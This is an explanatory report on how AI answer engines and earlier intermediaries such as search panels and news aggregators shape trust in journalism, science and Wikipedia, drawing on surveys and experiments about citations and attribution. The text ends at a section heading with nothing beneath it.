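# How AI answer engines affect trust in the science, journalism and reference works they summarise

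## Answer engines, knowledge institutions and the meaning of trust

An answer engine answers questions in text it generates, usually after retrieving web pages. Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, are answer engines, and so are the AI summaries that now appear above the links in ordinary search results, like Google's AI Overviews. Answer engines produce new wording, but most of the facts they condense come from other people's work, such as a reporter's call to a ministry, a laboratory's trial, or a paragraph that a Wikipedia volunteer wrote after comparing several books.

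Newsrooms, scientific journals, libraries and Wikipedia are knowledge institutions, which produce or check knowledge under public standards such as peer review or a corrections policy. Readers who get the substance of their work from an answer engine may stop trusting these institutions, trust the engine instead, or shift their trust to whichever outlet the answer names. Their trust may also change little. Many people already see AI summaries in search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 77% of US adults said they came across them at least sometimes. The share who said they saw them often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% a year earlier, though some of that rise may come from people noticing the summaries more.

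### From question to cited answer

Answer engines differ, but they typically search for sources, select passages, generate an answer and attach links. Suppose a local newspaper obtains hospital records and reports that infections at a regional hospital doubled in two years. A national news site publishes a rewrite that credits the local paper in the fourth paragraph. A user then asks an answer engine whether the hospital is safe.

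The engine first turns the question into one or more search queries, often using a language model to reword it. A search index then returns a ranked list of pages. The local paper may be missing from that list because it blocks the engine's crawler, keeps the story behind a paywall, or ranks below the national site. In that case, its name is lost before the engine starts writing its answer, unless the reworded query includes it.

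Whole pages are usually too long to use, so the system splits them into passages, scores each one for closeness to the query and keeps the best few. A common scoring method converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close the lists are. The selected passages may not include the page's headline, byline or date. The system may keep the paragraph with the infection figure but drop the one crediting the local paper. It can also drop caveats, since a sentence about small numbers or missing data is often some distance from the finding it qualifies.

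Next, the system gives a language model the question and the chosen passages, and instructs it to answer from those passages. The model produces text a fragment at a time, each fragment depending on everything before it, and paraphrases and merges the passages as it goes. "The newspaper found that infections had doubled" easily becomes "infections have doubled", which drops the attribution to the newspaper. The model can also draw on patterns from its training, which carry no reliable record of where a fact came from, so a single sentence may mix a detail from a retrieved page with one that has no traceable source. Some details will have no basis in either the retrieved pages or the training data.

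Answer engines add links to sources at or near the end of the process. In some systems, the retrieved passages are numbered and the model generates a number next to each claim. In others, a separate program compares the finished sentences with the passages and attaches the closest match. Either method can link a claim to a passage that is on the right topic but does not support it, or to one that supports only half of the sentence. A model that answers without searching has no passages to link to, and if a user asks it for references, it may generate a plausible title and author for a work that does not exist.

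A citation is a link or reference attached to part of an answer as its support, while attribution means saying in the answer who made a claim. An answer can link to the national site without mentioning any newspaper. Only users who inspect the link then see a source, and in this case it is not the outlet that did the original reporting. Misattribution is crediting a source with something it did not say, or crediting the wrong source. An answer that says "according to the local newspaper, the hospital is unsafe" is a misattribution, because the newspaper reported an infection rate and did not conclude that the hospital was unsafe.

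### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means believing that a source is reliable. Reliance means acting on a source or going to it for answers. Trustworthiness is how reliable the source actually is. One is often present without another. Someone may trust a medical journal without ever opening it, and a careful newspaper may be trustworthy even though the public is hostile to it. Everyday speech and many headlines about AI blur these distinctions.

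Perhaps the most common mismatch is that people rely on sources they do not trust much. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), published by a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, documents this for social media, where people know that news is less dependable but keep using it because it is convenient. Something similar holds for AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI and 56% chose being able to interact in ordinary language, while only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. A rise in use therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in trust.

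Whether a fall in trust is a loss depends on how trustworthy the source is. Readers who grow warier of a journal that publishes weak studies are judging it more accurately. Damage occurs when trust no longer matches trustworthiness, for instance when readers trust a broadcaster less because of an error that an answer engine introduced, or believe an engine's wrong answer because a respected name appears beside it.

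### Telling erosion from redistribution

Erosion of trust is a fall in trust in an institution without a matching gain elsewhere. Redistribution is a movement of trust from institutions to the engine, or from some institutions to others. A decline in trust in newspapers could be either. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure the same people's trust in newspapers, the engine and the main alternatives at least twice. When people who take up an engine come to trust newspapers less, the change is redistribution if their trust in the engine or another outlet rises, and erosion if they trust nothing else more.

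The study must follow the same people over time. If half the residents of a town lost faith in the local paper over its politics, while the other half discovered a chatbot and liked it, the town's averages would suggest that trust had moved from the paper to the chatbot, even though no one had shifted trust from one to the other. The researcher also needs a comparison group that does not use the engine, since a whole population can become more suspicious for reasons unrelated to AI. Random assignment is better still, because people who choose to use an engine probably differ from those who don't in how much they trusted newspapers to begin with.

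Ordinary surveys fall well short of this, as a result from Sweden shows. *Svenska folket och AI 2026* (Insight Intelligence, 2026) found that the share of Swedes who trust AI to give them correct information rose 18 points in a year. For the first time, a majority (54%) use AI as a search tool. Yet attitudes to AI in general were more negative than in any earlier year of the survey, so people can trust a technology's answers more while thinking worse of the technology. Redistribution would require both a rise in trust in AI and a fall, among the same people, in trust in newspapers or reference works, and this result shows only the rise.

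Trust is also not a fixed quantity. A reader can come to trust both the engine and the newspaper more, or both less, and there is no common unit for checking whether a gain for one equals a loss for the other. Trust in an engine may also derive from trust in its sources. Someone who believes an answer because it cites a national broadcaster is still trusting the broadcaster, so a survey that counts this person as trusting AI mislabels that trust. Experiments that vary the citations can help separate trust in the engine from trust in its sources.

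### Three routes from the engine to the institution

An engine can affect an institution by changing whether readers know who did the work. If the hospital story reaches a thousand people without the local paper's name, it gives them no reason to think better or worse of the paper. This may still harm the paper, because reputations probably need upkeep. Jim Egan, lead author of the 2026 Digital News Report, says in the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* that people largely continue to trust the news providers they know best. An outlet has fewer chances to become familiar to readers if its work circulates without its name.

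Even when readers see a source's name, they may misplace credit and blame. They may praise the engine for an answer that relies on a newsroom's reporting, or think less of a newsroom because its logo appears next to a bad answer. More prominent attribution helps readers recognise the institution but also exposes it to more blame when the engine gets something wrong.

The last way answer engines can affect trust is by reducing the visits, money and volunteers that their sources depend on. Even an accurate answer with perfect attribution may leave the reader with no reason to click. A newspaper then loses the advertising view and the chance of a subscription, and Wikipedia loses someone who might have fixed a typo and stayed on as an editor. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that Simon sees pressure on publishers in discovery,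 brand attribution, data collection and monetisation. These pressures can grow when users accept an answer without visiting its source. The effect on trust is indirect and slow. Less money pays for less reporting and checking, which makes the sources less trustworthy, but readers may take years to notice, so surveys of trust could stay flat through most of the decline.

### Use and trust in 2026

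The most useful survey figures come from two Reuters Institute studies that seem to conflict at first. The June study, the Digital News Report, had 97,520 respondents in 48 markets, and its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers standalone chatbots used for news. The autumn study, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), asks about generative AI used for any purpose and covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to fg-zettelkasten's reading notes on the autumn study, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people per country online in August and September.

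| Share | Who answered | What they reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone, 48 markets | Using AI chatbots for news weekly | Reuters Institute, June |
| 1% | Everyone | AI as their main source of news | Reuters Institute, June |
| 37% | Everyone | Trusting most news most of the time | Reuters Institute, June |
| 20% | Everyone | Trusting news from AI chatbots | Reuters Institute, June |
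| 44% | Chatbot users | Trusting news from AI chatbots | Reuters Institute, June |
| 17% | Non-users | Trusting news from AI chatbots | Reuters Institute, June |
| 38% | Everyone, nine countries | Using AI to get information in the past week | Simon, autumn |
| 57% | Everyone, nine countries | Seeing or engaging with AI answers or summaries in the past week | Simon, autumn |
| 72% | People who used AI for news, nine countries | Trusting the answers | Simon, autumn |

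The figures for use, 10% and 38%, differ mostly because they cover different purposes. "Getting information" includes researching a topic, answering factual questions and much else besides news. In the autumn survey, the figure for news specifically was 9% in the six countries with past data, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024, and close to the June result. The smaller number is therefore the relevant one for newspapers, while the 38% is a better guide for journals and encyclopedias, because a question about a drug or a medieval king counts as information rather than news.

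The low public figure for trust, 20%, largely reflects the opinion of people who have not tried chatbots for news, because non-users far outnumber users. If "users" means the 10% who get news from chatbots, the weighted average of 44% for users and 17% for non-users is 19.7%, almost exactly the published figure.

That does not explain why users' trust is 44% in one survey and 72% in the other. The difference probably has more to do with what the surveys asked. The June survey asked about trust in news from AI chatbots in general, while the autumn survey asked people about the answers they got when they used AI for news themselves. People often rate their own experience above the category it belongs to. The surveys also covered different countries at different times, so the figures are not evidence that trust rose between them. In the autumn survey, trust was 75% among people who used AI for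 factual questions and 76% among those who used it for advice.

High trust among users probably has two causes. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to try them, and people who try them may find the answers good enough. The Reuters Institute found that people used chatbots for news more in markets where they trusted chatbot news more, and that this link was considerably stronger than for social media. It explains the difference by noting that people still deliberately ask chatbots for news, whereas they run into news on social media while doing something else. If that is right, the link should weaken as search engines show AI answers by default.

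In the June study, 33% of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. The practice ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Besides summarising the press, the engine may then redistribute trust within it by raising one outlet in the user's estimation and lowering another.

### Record-low trust in news and the case against AI

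The share of people who trust most news fell from 40% to 37%, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, in the same year that chatbot use for news rose from 7% to 10%. Direct use of chatbots appears to explain little of the fall. Suppose the extra three people in every hundred had abandoned all other news, and their average trust had dropped from 40% to the 20% that the public gives chatbot news. Overall trust would then have fallen by 0.6 of a point, rather than three. Even this overstates the effect, because only 1% call AI their main source.

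The pattern across countries also does not fit the claim that chatbots caused the fall in trust in news. The Reuters Institute found no increase in chatbot use for news in the United States or the United Kingdom, yet trust in news fell by five points in both, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations. In Spain, where chatbot use for news doubled, trust rose by two points. A handful of countries cannot settle a causal question, but anyone who blames chatbots has to explain why trust fell steeply in countries where their use did not increase.

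The timing of the fall in trust in news is not clear-cut. Trust held at 40% for three years before the 2026 decline, while generative AI spread quickly. Trust in governments, political parties and parliaments had been falling for much longer, with a marked drop for parliaments after the 2008 financial crisis. The Reuters Institute thinks this wider distrust, together with political attacks on journalists, accounts for part of the 2026 decline. In the five countries with the largest falls, trust in news overall dropped much further than trust in any individual news brand, which would be odd if readers were reacting mainly to particular outlets' reporting mistakes.

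This evidence doesn't rule out an effect of AI on trust. The 1% figure covers chatbots as a main source, and we can infer little from it about AI summaries in search, which far more people see, although Google keeps AI Overviews off many breaking-news queries. AI can also lower trust in news without answer engines. Concern about fake news rose four points to 62%, and the Reuters Institute lists deepfakes and low-grade AI content among the worries behind the rise in Western Europe.

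A better-supported explanation is dilution. People trust news less when they get it through platforms, so average trust falls as platforms supply more of their news, even if nobody changes their mind about any newspaper. Chatbots now add to that shift, but social media and video networks account for far more of it. The share of people who get news only from those networks rose from 6% in 2020 to 12% in 2026.

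## Search snippets, news aggregators and social feeds before AI answers

Search engines, news aggregators and social networks came between readers and publishers long before generative AI did. Kalogeropoulos and Newman (2017), in *‘I Saw the News on Facebook’*, cite a survey of 66,230 people in which 65% mainly came across news through indirect routes such as search, social media or email, while 32% mainly went straight to a news site or app. Researchers have studied in some detail how this affected visits to publishers and recognition of their names, but they know much less about how it affected trust.

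### Whether readers notice the outlet

Kalogeropoulos and Newman tested whether British readers could name the outlet behind a story they had recently read. They used a YouGov panel whose members let the polling company record their browsing on desktop and laptop computers. For four weeks in March and April 2017, YouGov logged each time a panellist spent at least five seconds on an article at one of about 20 leading news sites, and how the panellist got there. Between 10 and 48 hours later, it showed some of these readers the headline and asked which site they had read the article on. In all, 1,609 people completed 3,128 surveys.

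The table gives the share who named the right outlet. The last column is calculated from the published totals without survey weights, so it is approximate.

| Route to the story | All readers | Readers for whom the outlet was their main online news source | Other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 81% | 92% | about 63% |
| Social media | 47% | 80% | about 38% |
| Search | 37% | 72% | about 32% |

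Among an outlet's regular readers, the share who named the outlet was 20 points higher for direct visits than for search. Among everyone else, the gap was about 30 points. Kalogeropoulos and Newman, who stress loyalty, therefore go too far in saying that the differences between routes almost disappear among regular readers. Loyalty does matter, because 62% of the direct visits came from people reading their main source, against 13% of the search visits. If the search visitors had included the same proportion of loyal readers as the direct visitors, about 57% of them would have named the outlet, rather than 37%. The mix of readers thus accounts for a little under half of the 44-point gap between direct visits and search.

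The rest could come from the route itself or from other differences among the readers. In *Do people know where they get their news from?*, Nielsen (2018) describes *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, a follow-up article with Kalogeropoulos and Richard Fletcher that used the same tracking study. It controls for demographics and media habits and still finds a large advantage for direct visits. How much of the story people read and how interested they were in news also made a difference. The design favours direct visits in one way, though, because the researchers counted a visit as direct when the reader came from another page of the same site. These readers had usually seen the outlet's name at least twice.

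Recognition also varied by outlet. Among readers who came from search, 61% could name the outlet for a BBC story and 58% for a Guardian story, but only 19% could for one from the Independent or the Mirror. Most people who failed to name the outlet said they couldn't remember. The next most common response was the BBC, at 12% for stories found through social media. A famous broadcaster can therefore get some of the credit for less familiar newsrooms' work.

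More people remembered the route than the outlet. Of those who came from social media, 67% remembered doing so, as did 57% of those who came from search. Kalogeropoulos and Newman read this as a sign that platforms get more credit than publishers. It may be, but people can remember finding a story on Facebook without believing that Facebook reported it, and there are fewer routes than news sites to mix up. The study covers only stories that people opened, not headlines they read in a feed and scrolled past.

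### Wikipedia inside Google's results

In 2012, Google went beyond listing links when it introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Google used it to show "knowledge panels", boxes that summarise the subject of a search and list key facts about it, and "rich answers", which reply directly to a question. Much of the material came from Wikipedia. McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, found Wikipedia content in 60% of the panels their participants saw.

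Researchers hid Wikipedia content from Google's results and observed what people did. In the first of two experiments, 22 people from a university used a browser extension for two to three weeks without knowing its purpose. At the start of each search session, the extension randomly did one of three things: it left Google's results alone, removed the panels and answers that might draw on Wikipedia, or removed those and every Wikipedia link. Participants clicked on something in 26.1% of searches when Wikipedia links appeared, compared with 14.0% when the extension had hidden them. The drop is large, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance once the analysis accounts for repeated searches by the same person.

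Wikipedia therefore seems to make Google more useful, and probably adds to the trust people place in its results. Wikipedia depends on Google even more. Of the 298 visits to Wikipedia in the experiment, 84.5% began with a Google search. This count includes further Wikipedia pages that people opened within half an hour of arriving.

The second experiment tested whether the panels kept people away from Wikipedia. McMahon and colleagues paid 224 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look up seven pieces of information each. For a random portion of them, the extension removed the panels and answers but kept the links. On four types of question (travel, current events, films and celebrities), the panels cut the share of searches that led to a Wikipedia visit by nearly half, from 20.5% to 11.1%.

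That figure probably overstates the effect on Wikipedia's total traffic, because the researchers chose most of the questions and the comparison leaves out searches where Google would not have shown a panel. In the first experiment, where people searched for whatever they liked, the data suggested the same effect but were too limited to be conclusive. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, checked its own records in 2015 and found that the share of its traffic coming from Google was rising slightly. Unlike the experiment, however, those records cannot show what would have happened without the panels.

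The panels also changed which sites got credit. When participants said where they had found their information, 52% named Google with the panels present and 9% without them. Wikipedia's share fell from 34% without the panels to 22% with them. Google's gain of 43 points is much larger than Wikipedia's loss of 12, so most of it came at the expense of other sites or vaguer replies. Some of these people were accurate, since they had read the fact on Google's page, but the volunteers who wrote it still went uncredited.

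### Taraborelli's worry about editors

Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, had already warned in 2015 that search engines had "become, by and large, answer engines" and that links and citations were becoming less prominent. The abstract for the talk, reproduced on Stanford SNAP's *Invited Speakers* page, gave the example of asking a search engine how long goats live and getting a direct reply of 15 to 18 years. The argument became known as the paradox of reuse. Wikipedia's volunteers make Google's answers better, and better answers give people less reason to visit Wikipedia. Fewer visitors then see the edit button or the appeal for donations, so Wikipedia gains fewer editors and less money. If its articles get worse as a result, the answers that draw on them will too.

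Parts of this chain have good support. People have to visit Wikipedia to edit it, most visits in McMahon and colleagues' experiment came through Google, and banners on the site brought in almost 60% of the Foundation's revenue at the time. The link from visits to editors is weaker. In *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*, nmvg cites a rough 2011 estimate by the researcher Benjamin Mako Hill that 99.98% of readers never edit. If every reader were equally likely to become an editor, Wikipedia would lose 200 editors for every million readers it lost. But many of the readers it loses to a panel wanted only a single fact, such as a date or a goat's lifespan, and they were perhaps less likely than most to become editors.

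Researchers writing in The Signpost (2020), a newspaper produced by Wikipedia's volunteers, showed that the number of contributors to most of Wikipedia's large language editions had been shrinking while readership and other uses steadily rose. More readers evidently did not bring more editors, so something else was keeping people from joining or staying. Taraborelli could still be right, because a community that already struggles to recruit may suffer more from a loss of visitors. But none of these studies compared edits with and without the panels, so the last and most important step in the paradox remains a plausible guess.

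The Signpost's *Wikimedia's Dario Taraborelli quoted on Google's Knowledge Graph in The Washington Post* (2016) reports Taraborelli's second objection, that unsourced panels undermine "people's ability to verify information". McMahon and colleagues' data partly support this. Only 7% of the rich answers that participants saw lacked a citation, but the individual facts in knowledge panels almost never had one. One likely reason is that many of those facts came from Wikidata, a database that Wikimedia volunteers also maintain. Its licence lets anyone reuse its data without credit, so Google had no legal duty to name it.

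Wikipedia is also an intermediary, since its articles condense books, newspapers and journals, and it sends few readers to other sites. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) puts the average click-through rate of its external links at 0.08%, although the English edition is so large that this still produced 43 million clicks in a month. A low click-through rate alone does not show that an intermediary has made its sources less accountable. A Wikipedia reader who doubts a sentence can usually find a footnote beside it, and other people check those footnotes even if that reader never does. Google's panels often gave readers no source to follow.

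### When Google News closed in Spain

Newspapers had similar fears about news aggregators, services such as Google News that list other outlets' stories with a headline, a few lines of text and a link. Economists distinguish two effects. An aggregator can expand the market by leading people to stories and outlets they would not otherwise have found. It can also substitute for the original stories if people read only the headlines. Publishers gain if the first effect is larger.

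Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, state formally when an aggregator complements publishers and when it substitutes for them. It complements them if a person reads at least as many pages on publishers' sites with the aggregator as without it, and substitutes for them if the person reads fewer. The count includes pages reached through the aggregator and by other routes, but not the aggregator's own front page.

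A dispute in Spain let researchers observe both situations. A new copyright law required aggregators to pay publishers for displaying links with excerpts, and publishers could not waive the fee. Google responded by shutting the Spanish edition of Google News on 16 December 2014. Athey and her co-authors had browsing records from more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products. They matched each Google News user with a non-user who read the same kinds of news in the same quantities after the shutdown. Since neither had Google News by then, equal reading suggests similar tastes, so the researchers could attribute any earlier difference in their reading to the aggregator.

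Before the shutdown, the Google News users read about 20% more news than their matches and viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' sites. Roughly half of the extra reading therefore took place on Google News, but publishers still gained page views. Small publishers received most of the benefit. Large publishers saw no significant change in total traffic after the shutdown, as people visited their home pages more and their articles less. Former users also read less breaking news, hard news and news on subjects that their favourite outlets covered poorly.

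Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, studied the same shutdown with site-wide traffic data, using French newspapers to estimate what would have happened in Spain without it. Daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by 11%, though the later journal version gives a range of 8% to 14%. Direct visits fell by 14%, when they should have risen if the aggregator had been taking readers from publishers. Calzada and Gil suggest that Google News had made people more aware of the outlets, some of which they then visited directly.

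Athey and colleagues treat the two results as almost identical, but the results measure different things. The 10% is the change among people who used Google News, while the 11% is the change in all visits to Spanish outlets, including those by people who never used it. If the closure had affected only Google News users, the change in all visits would have been smaller than 10%. Either the closure affected other readers too, perhaps because several smaller aggregators shut at around the same time, or the comparison with France picked up something else happening in Spain. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

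A milder dispute in Germany gives some idea of how much the excerpts mattered. In October 2014 Google asked German publishers to waive any claim to payment if they wanted normal listings, and said it would shorten the excerpts of those who refused. Calzada and Gil found no significant change in visits across all the outlets that refused, but a 7% fall at those controlled by Axel Springer, one of the country's largest publishers. The company gave in after about two weeks. Its rivals still had full excerpts, so the loss reflects a competitive disadvantage as well as the missing text.

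Another dispute, between Google and the Associated Press (AP), led Google News to drop AP stories for a time. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker compared where people went immediately after Google News with where they went after Yahoo! News, which still carried AP. According to Calzada and Gil's summary of the study, Google News users became less likely to go on to other news sites, but traffic to Google News stayed about the same relative to Yahoo! News. People had apparently used the AP stories as a starting point for further reading.

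Taking material out of the aggregator reduced visits to publishers in both the Spanish case, which removed a whole service, and the AP case, which removed a single supplier. This is the opposite of what substitution predicts. Neither case shows that publishers gained reputation along with readers. The British tracking study suggests that many did not, because the small, less familiar outlets that gain most from aggregators are probably the ones whose names search visitors forget. The extra readers may also go to an outlet that copied a story rather than the newsroom that reported it. Calzada and Gil cite research on 84 French outlets which found that half of online news production was copied and pasted.

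### The gap in trust between platforms and news overall

People trust news on platforms less than news overall, which helps to explain the record low of 2026, but the gap varies by platform. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 22% of people trust news on social media, 15 points below the 37% who trust most news overall. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026) reports the institute's figure for search engines as 32%, five points below.

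Surveys of trust in news on social media include people who don't get news there, so low trust overall doesn't by itself show that a story loses credibility by appearing in a feed. Non-users account for much of the low trust in chatbots, but they matter less for social media, because 54% of people get news from social media or video networks. Even if every non-user distrusted news there, trust among users could be no higher than about 41%. If non-users trusted it half as often as users did, the figure for users would be around 29%, still well below trust in news overall.

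Differences in content are a better explanation. A social feed mixes newspaper articles with rumours, jokes, influencers and posts by relatives, so a person who distrusts "news on social media" may be judging the mixture fairly. Search results for a news topic are more often publishers' own articles, so trust in them is close to trust in news in general. Searchers have also chosen the subject and can choose an outlet they know, so content is not the only difference.

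Who uses a platform also matters. The Reuters Institute finds that trust has held up better among people who follow the news closely, whereas most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are not there for news. In Spain, people who got their news mainly from social media and video networks were unhappy on balance with the media's coverage of all six major stories in the survey, while those who relied mainly on television were content with three. Feeds may make people think less of journalism, or people who already think little of it may drift towards feeds. To find out, researchers would have to show the same story, under the same outlet's name, to some people in a feed and to others on the outlet's site. The survey averages cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so they are weak evidence that platforms damage trust in the outlets they carry.

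### When the intermediary writes the answer

The reassuring results about aggregators are the least likely to apply to answer engines, because a generated answer may give readers everything they wanted, while a headline and two lines of text tell them that a story exists but leave out most of it. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) makes this distinction between supplying information and sending people to it, and estimates that Google's AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5%.

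Knowledge panels are a closer precedent because they too put facts from elsewhere on the search page, where they could end the search. Together with the German dispute, they suggest that a longer excerpt attracts visits to a publisher as long as it leaves readers wanting more, but reduces visits once it satisfies them. How much text satisfies readers depends on the question. One sentence is enough to tell them how long goats live, while a summary of a long investigation might still persuade some people to read the original. Panels could handle only simple facts, but answer engines can handle far more complicated questions, so more kinds of publisher now risk losing visits.

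In the 2026 Digital News Report, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 44% for search and 36% for social media. These figures are self-reported and come from rather different groups, since chatbot users are unusually keen followers of news. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely than the others to say they clicked to verify the story or learn about its source, so some of these visits may be checks on the answer engine.

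The findings on recognition probably apply to AI answers too, with even fewer readers remembering the outlet. The search visitors who forgot the outlet's name had spent at least five seconds on its page, with its logo in front of them. Someone who reads only a generated answer sees less of the outlet, unless the answer names it prominently. Loyal readers may also lose some of their advantage. Kalogeropoulos and Newman think familiarity with an outlet's tone and style helped people recognise it, and an answer engine replaces that style with its own wording.

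The trust figures for search and social media apply less well to answer engines, because those services mostly passed on what other people had written. Readers might distrust the mixture, but they still saw a newspaper's own sentences. Answer engines write their own text and can present a disputed matter as fact. Knowledge panels already did this to a small extent. McMahon and colleagues cite work by Heather Ford and Mark Graham showing that Google labelled Taiwan an independent nation, although only a minority of countries recognise it as one. None of these earlier studies tested whether readers who spot such a mistake blame the intermediary or the source.

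## Experiments on how citations and named sources affect trust

Experiments on answer engines have mostly tested what makes people believe an answer, rather than whom they blame when it is wrong. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports one of the larger experiments, with 4,927 participants in the United States. Li and Aral changed the label on an answer and the material around it but never its wording, so the wording could not explain differences in trust.

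### The same text with and without an AI label

In January 2024 Li and Aral entered nine queries into Google, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. They saved the answers from the feature now called AI Overviews. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly divided them into six groups, which all read the same nine answers.

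Li and Aral showed one group the plain text and told them that AI had generated it. They showed another group the text in the box that Google uses for "featured snippets" (extracts from web pages that appear above the ordinary links) and told them that AI had not written it. The other four groups saw the AI-labelled text with references, coloured highlighting, feedback from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works.

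After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings to measure trust. The bias rating matched the other ratings least closely on every question, so some people evidently believed an answer while thinking it slanted. Participants also gave a sixth rating, for whether they would share the answer with a friend.

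The table gives the average differences in points on the seven-point scale. An asterisk marks those that could easily be chance.

| Change to the answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI label instead of an ordinary search label | −0.04* | −0.14 |
| References added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One reference broken or irrelevant, instead of all valid | −0.02* | −0.01* |
| Uncertainty highlighting added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
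| Highlighting on doubtful passages only, instead of on doubtful and supported ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Low approval from other users instead of high | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Explanation of AI search added | −0.01* | +0.01* |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but one of their own checks undermines this. Their main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, although someone who rates one answer generously will probably rate the next generously too. As a check, they randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often a gap at least as large as the original appeared by chance. This happened in 27% of the reshuffles for the effect of the AI label on trust and 3% for the effect of references, so the evidence for the effect of references is stronger.

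The label's effect on sharing also passed the check. People may hesitate to share something written by AI even when they believe it about as much as they would an ordinary search result.

This comparison provides little evidence about trust in newspapers or journals, because Li and Aral removed the references from both the AI answer and the extract. A real featured snippet names the site it comes from, and readers might well respond differently to an extract with a known outlet's name on it.

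### What references add, even bad ones

References raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect given that ratings of the same answers typically differed from the average by more than a point. References clearly raised trust in the answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI, but not in those about gun control, immigration, tax, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may have had firmer views on most of the subjects in the second group, which would make references less likely to affect their trust.

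Li and Aral tested whether the quality of the references mattered by replacing one link in some of the answers. In five of the seven answers used for this test, the replacement link was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance, and the data make a fall of more than about 0.05 points unlikely. One bad link therefore reduced the trust gained from references by around half at most, and possibly not at all.

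Each answer still contained good links, so Li and Aral's description of this as trust in "hallucinated" references makes the test sound harsher than it was. The result doesn't show that people would trust an answer as much if all its references were invented. Participants also had little chance of noticing the problem, because those shown references made about one extra click for every three pages, and many of those clicks would have gone to links that worked.

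Li and Aral left two answers out of this test because Google's original versions were already faulty. One, on how governments fight inflation, recommended higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article on fighting deflation, which could have alerted readers to the mistake, yet this was one of the three answers in which references clearly raised trust.

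The participants resembled the US population in gender and ethnicity, but 58% leaned Democratic and 24% Republican. References increased trust more among Democrats, so the effect in the whole population may be somewhat smaller than the average effect in this sample.

### Signals of doubt and approval

Google has offered a feature that colours parts of an AI answer according to what a web search finds. In Li and Aral's version, statements were green if the search had found similar content and orange if it had found different content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

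Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points overall, but nearly all of the fall seems to come from the orange-only version, where trust was 0.34 points lower than in the version with both orange and green. If each version made up roughly half of the answers, orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and the two colours together barely changed it. Li and Aral say that highlighting reduces trust whether the engine's confidence is high or low, but they never tested green alone.

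Lower trust in the orange version may also have been sensible, because Li and Aral had checked the highlighted claims and found conflicting evidence online. In that respect, the warning colour worked better than a reference, which raised trust without helping people tell a sound answer from a faulty one.

Li and Aral added a line saying that a certain percentage of users had found AI information on the topic helpful. They picked the percentage at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others, so it had no connection to quality. By the same rough calculation as before, a high percentage raised trust by about a tenth of a point, as much as references did. Many participants may therefore have taken references as a general sign of quality, much like a good review, rather than as evidence for particular claims.

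### Citations on questions people chose themselves

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 participants to type in ten questions each, of any kind. ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), answered them. The researchers cut the answers to three sentences and displayed them with zero, one or five citations. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

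The citations were small numbers in brackets that showed a web address when a participant moved the mouse over them. Some participants got relevant citations, which the researchers found by running the finished answer through a Google search. These pages might support the answer, but they were not its source. Other participants got random citations, which came from questions that earlier participants had asked.

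Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, those with one citation scored 8.10 and those with five scored 8.17. The difference between one and five is small enough to be due to chance, so one citation did about as well as five.

Ding and colleagues also report that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points, and a rough calculation suggests that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

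The gap in ratings between answers with random citations and those with relevant ones is more likely to have arisen because the people who happened to receive random citations were slightly harsher raters than because participants checked the citations. The two kinds looked identical until a participant hovered over a citation, which happened in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. To account for the whole gap, each check would have had to lower a rating by nearly three points, but the random-citation answers that people checked still averaged 7.55.

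Such chance results can look statistically significant here because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. The same problem makes the overall benefit of citations less certain than Ding and colleagues suggest. Li and Aral also found a benefit in a much larger sample and after a stricter check, so the benefit is probably real but modest.

### Who checks an answer

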